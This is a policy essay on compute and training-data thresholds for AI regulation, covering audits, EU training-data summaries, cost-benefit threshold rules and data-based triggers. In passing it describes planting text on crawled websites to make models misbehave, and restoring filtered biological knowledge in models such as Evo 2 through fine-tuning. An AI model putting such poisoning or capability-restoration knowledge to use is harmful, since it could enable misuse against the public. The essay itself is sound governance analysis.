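The check fails if the company also falsifies its logs, so an auditor would prefer records from someone else. Cloud companies already record chip hours, chip types and power use for billing, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as usable for monitoring now. It also describes software that recognised AI training from signals such as power and network use with 95% accuracy, across ten kinds of model. That result comes from customers who were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the software against attempts to hide training.

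Cloud records help less when a developer owns its data centres or divides the work between several cloud companies. There is also a legal obstacle, because about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers could voluntarily request the records from their cloud company and submit them as proof of compliance.

To find training runs that nobody has declared, regulators could keep a map of large computing clusters, using company announcements, chip sales and satellite images. They could also look more closely at any model that does much better on tests than its reported compute would predict, although good data or a better training method could have the same effect. Employees may be the best source, because they can report hidden datasets as well as hidden runs. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests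 for information* reports that the EU's AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool.

Chips could one day keep a secure count of the operations they perform. NVIDIA's H100 already has operation counters, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and the chip's owner can interfere with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

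### Proving what a model learned from

After finding a dataset clean, an auditor still has to check whether the developer trained the model on it. The easiest safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of a file. The developer hashes its dataset before training and deposits the result with the regulator. At four bytes per token, 20 trillion tokens take up 80 terabytes, which one processor core can hash in about a day at a gigabyte per second. If the auditor hashes the files a year later and gets the same result, they are the original files. The match does not prove that the developer trained the model on them or that it used no other data.

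Proof-of-training-data is meant to close this gap. Hausenloy and colleagues describe it as an emerging method for showing that a developer has attributed its data correctly and used nothing forbidden, citing work by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud from 2023. In that approach, the developer saves copies of the model throughout training and records which data it used between one copy and the next. The auditor repeats the training for some of these intervals. If the recorded data are genuine, the repeated run should end very close to the next saved copy. A second test checks whether each copy does especially well on the data from the interval before it, since a model briefly becomes better at predicting text it has just seen.

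If training is divided into 1,000 intervals of 20 billion tokens each, an auditor who repeats ten of them uses 1% of the original compute. For the example company that is 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly $84,000 at the price of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP that Erben and colleagues quote. The company would also need more than a petabyte of storage for the saved copies. Checking ten random intervals gives a 65% chance of catching a developer that lied about a tenth of the 1,000, but only a 1% chance if it lied about one. Small rounding differences between runs make lies harder to detect, because a little extra data might change the model no more than the rounding does.

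Statistical tests need less cooperation from the developer. An auditor can check whether a model predicts a particular text suspiciously well or can be prompted to reproduce it. These tests work best for text that appeared many times in the training data. A document that appeared once among trillions of tokens has little effect on the model, so a negative result does not show that the document was absent.

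In principle, a developer could also prove mathematically that it ran the declared training on the declared data, without revealing the data. The proof requires extra computation for every step it covers, on top of a run that already costs millions of dollars. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms it reviewed. For now, hashes and partial reruns are more realistic, and both depend on records that the developer made during training.

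### The quality of the first public summaries

The EU's public summaries provide the best evidence so far of what developers disclose when the law requires it. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for every summary and found four, plus a Microsoft document with a similar structure. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. This was five months after the duty began and almost seven months before the Commission could enforce it. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggested that the large developers were delaying, each waiting for another to publish first. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, in Tech Policy Press, reported that the leading companies had still not published any summaries.

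Publication sped up around the start of enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin that includes two of the January study's three authors, had found 39 summaries by 7 August. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports 80 by early December. Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The timing suggests that enforcement contributed to the increase, though companies also released many new models during those months.

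The group scores each summary on up to 242 points. "Transparency" covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" covers whether people can find it, understand it and act on it. These are the grades for the 64 summaries it had assessed by December:

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 6 | 7 |
| B+ or B | 9 | 4 |
| C+ or C | 46 | 26 |
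| D+ or D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

The six A grades for transparency went to models from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Aleph Alpha. No model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI scored above C+ on either measure.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) explains the low grades in August. Most providers named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but did not identify which of its periodic versions they had used, so nobody could look up which pages those versions contained. The reviewers found no provider that listed the websites it had crawled, although the form asks for the largest domains. Some left out the names of their crawlers, which website owners need in order to block them. Others used noncommittal wording, such as saying that the company "may" use a certain method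 to filter illegal content.

The reviewers had difficulty even finding the summaries. Providers have to publish them on their websites and on the model's public distribution channels, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains, but the reviewers found several only by accident. They also could not easily tell which models a summary covered. Google used one summary for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones that often showed important differences between related models.

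In December the group listed another 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none. The list is preliminary, and a summary for a related model may cover some of them. In August, for instance, the reviewers could not tell whether OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.6 Luna was also meant to cover GPT-5.6 Sol.

The grades are an imperfect measure of compliance. The scoring treats the form's optional fields as mandatory, so a provider can lose points for omitting something the law does not require. In the January study, one person scored each summary and a second checked the result, so the study did not measure how much two independent scorers would differ. More importantly, the reviewers had no access to the datasets, so a detailed but false summary could get a good grade. A company with little to disclose can also do well. Bria AI, which reported training its image model only on licensed data,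 scored 87% for transparency in January, partly because the form requires little information about licences.

### Secrecy and access

Developers object that detailed disclosure would reveal what makes their models good. Choosing the data and its proportions can take months of experiments, and a competitor could quickly copy the result. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons accepted the idea of a summary but warned that it would add costs, require more staff and put trade secrets at risk.

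Another objection is that attackers could use a precise public list of the websites a developer crawls to choose where to plant text that makes models misbehave. Hausenloy and colleagues also warn that a thief who obtained the pre-training data could build a model of similar quality, so every extra copy given to an auditor adds some risk.

The EU form partly addresses this by asking for more detail about some sources than others and by leaving the exact mix out of the summary. *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* (Scannell, Moore and Keaveny, 2025) describes the result as "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail". But trade secrecy does not explain all the omissions that reviewers found. A crawler normally gives its name to every website it visits, so leaving the name out of the summary protects very little. The detailed summaries from Pleias and the Swiss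 AI Initiative show that the form is workable, although an open project has less to lose from disclosure than a company whose dataset is its main advantage.

Information that is too sensitive to publish can still go to an auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that a few members of the audit team examine the most sensitive material at the company's offices, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could analyse material that even they should not see and pass on only its findings. The public would get a redacted report, while the company's board, and in some cases the regulator, would get the full one. An auditor could use this arrangement to search training data for laboratory protocols without taking a copy away. The public report could state whether the developer's account was accurate without revealing the data mix.

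The reliability of an audit report depends on how much the auditor had to trust the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, which the paper recommends as the next goal for the leading developers, auditors have more access to internal information and rely less on the company's statements. An auditor could rule out significant deception, such as an undisclosed dataset, only at the fourth level. Neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

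## Choosing the figure

The right compute threshold depends on the duty it triggers. Keeping records costs little, so a legislator can reasonably require it of many developers whose models will turn out to be harmless. An outside audit costs far more and takes up the time of scarce experts, so it makes sense only for models that are fairly likely to need one.

### Weighing benefit against cost

A simple rule makes this comparison explicit. It is an illustration and does not come from any law. A duty is worth imposing on a model trained with compute C when

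p(C) × B > K

p(C) is the chance that the model is one the duty targets, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. B is the benefit of the duty if the model is of that kind. K is the duty's combined cost to the developer and the regulator, which they pay whether or not the model is dangerous. Dividing both sides by B gives p(C) > K/B, so the threshold belongs at the compute level where p(C) reaches K/B.

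Suppose keeping full records of a model's training data costs $50,000 and is worth $5 million if the model is dangerous, because investigators can quickly find out what it learned from. An outside audit costs $2 million and is worth $10 million. The table uses invented values of p that rise with compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chance that the model is dangerous | Expected benefit of records (cost $50,000) | Expected benefit of an audit (cost $2 million) |
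|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.2% | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 10^24 | 2% | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 10^25 | 10% | $500,000 | $1 million |
| 10^26 | 40% | $2 million | $4 million |

Records are worth their cost once p passes 1%, and audits once it passes 20%. If p rises smoothly between the rows, the threshold for records should be about 5 × 10^23 FLOP and the threshold for audits about 3 × 10^25, or about 60 times higher. A law that used one figure for both duties would either require audits of many harmless models or fail to require many useful records.

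The result is sensitive to B, which is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate. If an audit of a dangerous model were worth $100 million, audits would break even at p = 2%, and the audit threshold would fall to 10^24. People who think an AI-assisted catastrophe is plausible will therefore want audits for many more models than people who don't, even if they agree about everything else. The rule also leaves out the number of qualified auditors, which at some point limits how many models can be audited.

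The rule also implies that compute is a poor trigger for some data duties. If half of the developers at every model size copied protected books, p would be 50% in every row, and the duty would be worth imposing on everyone or no one unless its benefit or cost changed with scale. Small models trained on hazardous data pose a different problem, because their p can be high at very low compute.

### Models above each figure

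The number of models above a threshold determines how much work the duty creates. Epoch AI calls models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP "large-scale", and it had found about 200 by the end of 2024. Many more developers have passed that level since.

Epoch AI had identified over 30 models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold by June 2025. Because few developers publish their compute, its researchers reviewed recent releases from seven companies known to have enough chips: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance. To find models from lesser-known developers, they looked for models that scored at least as well on tests as the weakest ones known to exceed the threshold. This method depends on public releases and test results, so it can miss models that companies use only internally.

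Secondary reports give conflicting figures. Tech Jack Solutions put Epoch AI's count of models above 10^25 FLOP at 12 on its blog in April 2026, and at more than 30 a month later. The lower figure can't be a full count, because Epoch AI's list is cumulative and had passed 30 the year before. The higher figure is probably out of date, because developers announced about two such models a month during 2024, and at that rate the total would now be above 60.

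Counting models above 10^26 FLOP is harder, since few companies train at that scale and most keep their figures secret. Epoch AI used past trends to relate the main inputs of AI development to the number of models at each level of compute. It projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Even the low end of the 10^25 range is several times the number Epoch AI had found in mid-2025.

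| Threshold (FLOP) | Chip cost of the final training run | Models found or projected | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | $70,000 | About 200 by the end of 2024 | – |
| 10^25 | $7 million | Over 30 by June 2025 | 103–306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 | $70 million | About 10 by 2026 (projection) | 45–148 by the end of 2028 |

The costs are Heim and Koessler's optimistic 2024 prices, scaled in proportion to compute. Epoch AI estimates that training a model above 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars, so $7 million is a low estimate.

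Each large company trains several models, so there are far fewer developers than models. The difference matters because some duties apply once per company and others once per model. In the EU, for example, a new model needs its own account of the training data but not its own copyright policy.

### The cost of complying

There are few good estimates of what these duties cost, so the debate relies on indirect evidence. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes the Illinois audit law as not particularly burdensome, and notes that it covers only the very largest developers and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Their support suggests that the largest companies can afford an audit, but it is little evidence of what a small company could afford.

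At the invented prices above, a $2 million audit adds about 3% to the cost of a $70 million training run but 29% to a $7 million one. Records that cost $50,000 add less than 1% to the $7 million run but would add 71% to a run at 10^23 FLOP. A developer of that size would probably have a smaller dataset, though, and could keep simpler records.

Most of these costs do not shrink much for a smaller model. A company has to pay someone to design a record-keeping system whether its crawler collects one trillion tokens or twenty. A low threshold therefore burdens developers just above it the most, even if the duty is the same for everyone.

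### Aim, capacity and burden

Erben and colleagues say that a regulator setting a threshold must balance the aim of the rule, its own capacity and the burden on the market. They recommend using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which regulators would then examine closely. They advise against tying a threshold to a fixed level of capability, since developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. They also say that scientific evidence is not enough to decide which models a threshold should cover, because the choice depends on the law's purpose.

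A limit of 10 to 20 models makes sense if each one needs close study. An office with 20 reviewers who each work 200 days a year would have 4,000 working days. If a full audit takes 250 of those days, the office can do 16 a year. Auditing 103 models every year would take about 130 reviewers, and auditing 306 would take more than 380. Developers will have withdrawn some older models by 2028, so the workload would be lower, but an office of 20 would still have to leave out most models.

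Record-keeping is different because the developer keeps the files and the regulator reads them only when it has a reason to. Another hundred companies with records need not add to the regulator's work. If each file it requests takes two days to review, the regulator could review 200 files a year in a tenth of its time. Its capacity is therefore little reason to set a high threshold for this duty.

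The burden on the market still matters, though it is small for a developer that keeps records while collecting the data, but the purpose of the records matters most. If they are meant to help investigators trace a dangerous ability to its source, they are most useful for capable models, and a threshold between 10^23 and 10^25 is easy to defend. If they are meant to help authors find out who copied their books, the same threshold would leave out many of the developers concerned.

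The kind of dataset report that Hausenloy and colleagues propose falls between the two. The developer does much the same work as for records, but someone in government has to read every report, so government capacity is again a reason for a higher threshold. The regulator could avoid this by collecting reports from every developer above a low threshold and reading only a sample, though it would then have to store a lot of sensitive information securely.

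### Adding revenue, spending or users

Legislators often add a financial condition. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. California's SB 53 instead uses compute alone for its basic duties and reserves the heavier ones for companies with high revenue.

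The financial conditions mainly separate developers that can afford to comply from those that can't. A $2 million audit is 0.4% of $500 million in revenue, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $5 million. Such a start-up might still have trained a dangerous model, and exempting it does not reduce that danger. A revenue condition alone also leaves out a company that has raised billions from investors but does not yet have much revenue. The spending condition in Anthropic's proposal would cover that company.

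The number of users is a better measure of how many people a model could affect. Under Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, the Commission can consider a model's reach when deciding whether to designate it, and a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of users matters a great deal for harms that spread through ordinary use, such as biased answers, but less for biological weapons, since one user may be enough to cause the harm.

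These conditions also become clear at different times. A developer can predict compute and spending when it plans a model, but annual revenue is only certain at the end of the year, and nobody knows before release how many users a model will attract. By the time of release, the developer has already gathered its data. A condition about users would therefore work for a duty to publish a summary after release, but would be a poor trigger for keeping records during collection. A start-up that expected to stay small could have 10,000 business customers and no record of where its training text came from.

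Extra conditions can also undermine the duty's purpose. Two companies could train equally capable models on the same pirated books, yet only the richer one would have to disclose them. Exempting the smaller company from an audit may be a reasonable compromise. Exempting it from keeping basic records is harder to justify, since even a start-up that can spend $7 million on chips can afford to keep them.

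### The jump at the line

Near a threshold, a small difference in compute makes a large difference in duties. Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and passing 10^25 triggers the $2 million audit. If the developer stops at 9.9 × 10^24, it uses 10% less compute and saves about $770,000 on chips plus the $2 million. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that a language model's error falls very slowly as compute grows, roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.05. By that formula, the smaller run raises the error by only about 0.5%. Many developers would accept this, so regulators could expect a cluster of models just under the threshold.

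The same $2 million audit would distort the decision much less at a threshold of 10^26, where the last 10% of the run costs about $7.7 million. A developer willing to pay that for a slightly better model is less likely to give it up to avoid the cost of the audit. At 10^25, the audit costs more than twice as much as the compute the developer would save by staying below the threshold.

Legislators can reduce the jump by adding duties in steps. The figures in this example are again only an illustration:

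| Training compute (FLOP) | Duty added |
|---|---|
| 10^24 | Keep records of data sources, licences and filtering |
| 10^25 | Send the regulator a report based on those records |
| 10^26 | Allow an outside auditor to check the report against the data |

Each step builds on work the developer has already done. A company that has kept records since 10^24 FLOP can produce the report at 10^25 with fairly little extra work, and an auditor at 10^26 has existing documents to check. The arrangement also helps a company that extends its training run and unexpectedly passes 10^25, because it would have kept full records from the beginning.

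Some laws and bills already use steps, but for safety duties rather than data governance. An earlier version of the federal FRONTIER Act required every developer above 10^26 operations to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Larger developers, defined by revenue and spending, also had to publish a safety framework, register, and undergo an annual audit. The bill set a further tier for the very largest. EU law has such steps only for closed models, because the documentation and safety duties for a qualifying open model begin at the same point.

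Each additional threshold requires another group of developers to estimate their compute carefully, and lawyers may spend time disputing a boundary that makes very little difference. Two or three thresholds probably provide most of the benefit.

### Objections to using compute alone

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier AI. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in 2025, found compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on a model's cost, but advised that for most purposes legislators should combine it with other measures, such as evidence about a model's risks or its effects once people use it.

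The advice is sound for an audit or any duty that could delay a release. By the time such a duty applies, a regulator can usually get better evidence than a FLOP count, and a mistake is expensive. The advice is less convincing for record-keeping, because developers have to start before there is a model to test or any users to count. Compute and spending are among the few things they can estimate at that stage. A legislator could follow the report by letting compute alone trigger record-keeping and requiring further evidence for more demanding duties.

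The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank in Brussels, objects that a compute threshold breaches technological neutrality, the principle that law should treat products according to what they do, whatever technique their makers used. The threshold favours techniques that need less training compute, even if the resulting models are just as capable and pose the same risks.

A compute threshold can impose data duties on one developer but not on another that uses the same dataset. Training a conventional model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, while training a mixture-of-experts model with 13 billion active parameters on the same text takes 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers only the first model, although the people whose work or personal details are in the dataset have the same interest in disclosure in both cases.

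A regulator can correct the result later, as the European Commission can by designating a smaller model or accepting a provider's rebuttal. This helps with safety duties, but designating a model after release cannot recover records that nobody kept. A lower threshold for records is a better solution, since 10^24 would cover both models in the example. The rule would still not be neutral between techniques, but the developer's choice would matter less often.

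A capability test would be more neutral, and regulators could use one to decide which finished models need an audit. They would still need another way to decide who should keep records before a model exists.

### The dispute over 10^25

In late 2026, a dispute broke out in the United States over whether Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP was too low. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 in 2025, calling its 10^26 threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warning that it might miss some powerful models. Its June 2026 framework proposed 10^25, along with the financial conditions. Anthropic based this scope on its understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires, and added that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later, as that amount falls.

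On 16 October, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic, which the company had shared with a small number of congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

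David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, responded the next day with a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but wrote that as drafted "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that small developers would find the costs harder to absorb than well-funded laboratories, which could gain an advantage. The article puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed figure.

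Sacks is right that many of the costs are fixed. Anthropic's framework would require a risk report at least every six months, a yearly certificate of compliance, regular work with an independent evaluator, and a report on each significantly more capable model. A company with one model would have to do much of the same work as a company with ten.

The financial conditions answer much of this objection for now. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* estimates that the proposal would cover only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. A start-up could train a model with well over 10^25 FLOP and not be covered, as long as its AI revenue and research spending stayed below the limits.

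Sacks's claim about what will "eventually" happen is harder to answer. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to pass the 10^25 threshold, until the financial conditions almost entirely determine who is covered. A software company with $500 million in AI revenue might then come under the rules because it trained a fairly ordinary model. The rules would still cover far less than most of Silicon Valley, provided that any final bill keeps both conditions.

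Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is a reason to choose the lower figure. Claude models are among the most capable available, so if this is right, a threshold of 10^26 leaves out much of what a leading developer releases. Such a law could still cover Anthropic. Under SB 53, a single model above 10^26 makes a company a frontier developer, although it must provide transparency reports only for the models above that threshold.

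McCandlish's statement is compatible with the 10^27 figure, since a few models could be far larger than the rest, but it makes the figure a poor guide to where dangerous capabilities begin. In the cost-benefit rule, Sacks emphasises K, the cost to smaller firms, while McCandlish's point concerns p, which could already be high below 10^26. They could both be right, and the financial conditions are an attempt to address both concerns. Each man also has an interest in the outcome, Sacks as an investor in technology companies and McCandlish as a founder of a company that would compete with the exempt firms.

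A lower threshold does not necessarily make a law stricter. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considered the leaked draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood, even though the Act's threshold was higher, at 10^26. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. Hashim also objected that the department could never set standards for the evaluators.

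None of the developer duties in Anthropic's framework requires an account of training data. Independent evaluators could read unredacted risk reports, access the company's most capable models and ask questions, but would have no express right to examine the datasets. Sacks's objection therefore applies to a much more expensive set of duties than record-keeping. A legislator could agree with him that 10^25 is too low for six-monthly risk reports and outside evaluations, and still require every developer above that figure to record where its data came from.

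## Thresholds that take the data itself into account

A law can also make training data part of the test for who has data duties. It could start the duties at a set amount of data, say 10 trillion tokens. It could name a kind of data, such as viral genomes, and cover anyone who trains a model on it. Or it could combine a kind of data with a compute threshold, as the United States briefly did for biology. Whether any of these improves on compute alone depends on how much of a model's ability comes from its data, and on whether a regulator can find out what the data were.

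### Small models with the right data

Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Data-Centric AI Governance* that regulators make a mistake when they define risky models by parameters or compute. A model can only draw on information from its training data or from what it is given in use. They suggest that a model with trillions of parameters might never be able to reason about chemical weapons if it were trained only on Shakespeare. A small model with well-chosen data can also match a much larger one and still fall below a size threshold.

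Their main example is image segmentation, in which a model marks the part of a picture that shows a particular object. They compare two models on RefCOCO, a standard test that scores how well the marked area overlaps with the correct one. UniLSeg, which has 170 million parameters, scored 81.7, while PaliGemma, a Google model about 18 times as large with 3 billion parameters, scored 73.4.

This result supports a narrower claim than the one the paper makes. UniLSeg is specialised for segmentation, while PaliGemma can also write captions and answer questions about pictures. The two models differ in design as well as in data, so the result doesn't show that data made the difference. It also compares the models' parameter counts, not their training compute. It does show that a specialised model can be far smaller than a general one and still beat it at one task, which matters if the task is dangerous.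 But it is weak evidence that a small model could match a large one across hundreds of tasks, and the EU's threshold for general-purpose models targets that kind of breadth.

Gupta and colleagues also cite a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that, after fine-tuning, outperformed GPT-3.5 at answering questions. They hypothesize that a model needs a minimum size to learn the form of its output, such as grammar, but that beyond that size, better data helps more than extra parameters. If they are right, size still matters up to a point, so their argument better supports combining a low compute threshold with a test of the data than dropping compute altogether.

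### Same compute, different data

A fairer test would hold compute constant and change only the data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. Each run took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6ND estimate, below even the EU's 10^23 criterion. The researchers trained one model on the full dataset and the others on data from which they had removed text on biology that might be relevant to weapons.

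Their filter had two stages. A program searched every document for terms on a list and passed those with fewer than two, about 92%. A small language model then classified the rest as documents to keep or remove. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything the program flagged, 8.4% of the documents in the main dataset. To keep the number of training tokens equal, the researchers repeated some of the remaining text.

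They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version, in which the model rates each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

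The filtered models were also hard to retrain. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the researchers had removed, more than ten times as many steps as models with safeguards added after training. This takes only about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used in the original run. The EU's rule for modified models begins at a third of the original compute, so it would not cover this fine-tuning.

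The filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt, and no defence the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts. The benchmark tests factual knowledge, which is only part of what building a weapon would require, and the models were weak for their size. Filtering may also work better for facts than for behaviour. Other teams that removed toxic text from training data found some of the resulting models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise scientific knowledge from a small number of documents but can pick up a tendency such as rudeness almost anywhere in the data.

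Still, this is much better evidence for the data-first argument than the segmentation scores are. The models had the same design, compute and number of tokens, so no compute or token threshold could have distinguished them.

In the experiment, the two-stage filter took about 0.83% of the compute used in training. The compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so the same filter would take only about 0.01% of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. The compute required is therefore a poor reason to exempt a developer from filtering. Deciding what to remove is harder, and O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little.

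### Leaving viruses out of Evo 2

Evo 2 is an open model trained on DNA instead of text. It treats each letter of DNA as a token, and its larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from the training data. The model predicted such genomes poorly. It predicted how mutations affect bacterial and human proteins about as well as leading specialised models, but its scores for proteins from viruses that infect humans had no correlation with the measured effects.

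This is a less controlled test than *Deep Ignorance*, because the developers did not train a second Evo 2 with the viruses included. The exclusion was also fairly easy to reverse. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that some of them fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans. The model then became better at predicting other such sequences and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity.

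Both studies suggest that the supply of data limits what someone can restore to a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly hazardous material may be harder still to assemble. Viral genomes, by contrast, are available in public databases. If a developer leaves public data out of an open model, anyone with modest computing resources and some skill can train the model on it.

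### Data is harder to observe than compute

A trigger has to be observable as well as relevant. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) agrees that governance should begin with data, citing an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code led it to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. But Singhal accepts, as Hausenloy and colleagues do, that data is much harder to police than large numbers of chips. Singhal writes, "Compute shows that training occurred, though not on what data".

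The chip-monitoring software in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) detects training from signals such as a chip's power draw and temperature. It has no access to the model or its data, so it cannot distinguish training on novels from training on viral genomes. Detecting the training itself is also uncertain. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no published study as of April 2026 had measured how often power-based methods wrongly flag other work as training.

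Singhal would therefore use both. Governments would decide in advance what data developers may train on and for what purposes. Statistical tests and hidden markers in documents would provide evidence of what a model had learned from, and national authorities would deal with breaches at the scale of a large training run. Proof of training data, which involves rerunning parts of the training, could strengthen that evidence if the developer had saved the records needed. A regulator could use these methods to investigate a developer it had already identified, but they are too complex for selecting which developers to scrutinize across a whole industry.

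### Counting tokens

Size is the easiest property of a dataset to write into law. Gupta and colleagues want thresholds to include it, and complain that existing documents refer to "large" amounts of data without giving a figure. They do not propose a figure either, and they leave the definition of a data point to future work, partly because the number of tokens in a text depends on how the developer divides it up. In the EU, dataset size is one of the criteria in Annex XIII that can support designation, but no duty begins at a particular number of tokens.

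*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission published in the German parliament's lobby register, argues for keeping compute as the measure rather than data size because "data quality, not volume, is what drives model risk or performance". It also argues that methods for measuring data have larger gaps than methods for measuring compute, and that providers already have to track compute for other purposes, such as estimating energy use. The submission is not neutral, since it also asks the European Commission to raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 FLOP and to stop counting the compute spent on synthetic data. It favours testing what a model can do over measuring either compute or data.

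Heim and Koessler, however, largely agree on this point. They rate training compute "high" for both ease of measurement and difficulty of circumvention, while the amount and quality of data get "medium" for the first and "medium to high" for the second. Developers can count tokens or bytes, but there is no standard measure of quality, and a small, good dataset can train a model as well as a large, poor one.

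A threshold of 10 trillion tokens would cover Qwen2.5-72B, which a threshold of 10^25 FLOP misses. It would also cover Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small model trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but not Nemotron-4 340B, which is over 40 times larger and used 9 trillion. It would miss Evo 2 and every model in *Deep Ignorance*. A developer could lower its token count by dividing text into longer tokens. If the law counted only distinct text, the developer could stay under the threshold by training on a smaller dataset several times.

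A size threshold makes more sense for privacy if it counts people instead of tokens. Heim and Koessler point out that existing thresholds for large-scale processing of personal data are mostly based on the number of people concerned. But a company with 15 trillion tokens of web text seldom knows how many people's data it contains, and would have to search the text for names and personal details to find out whether the duty applied.

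### The biological clause in Executive Order 14110

The best-known threshold with a data condition was in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained on "primarily biological sequence data". CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* noted that biological models would therefore get more oversight than general-purpose ones. These thresholds were provisional, and the Commerce Department was supposed to replace them with its own.

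Developers had to submit the same reports as for larger models, which did not require a list of datasets. The kind of data determined who had to report, but the report did not have to name the organisms the data came from.

The order did not define "biological sequence data". The term most naturally means strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA or proteins, and Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* uses it in roughly this way. But some biological models also learn from laboratory measurements, written descriptions or the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Officials would have had to decide whether those count towards the total, and whether a sequence generated by an AI model is biological data.

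The category is also very broad. In UniProtKB, a large public database of proteins, 97% of the entries come from organisms made of cells and only 2% from viruses, some of which cause disease. The threshold would have covered a large model trained on crop genomes but not a small one trained only on dangerous viruses.

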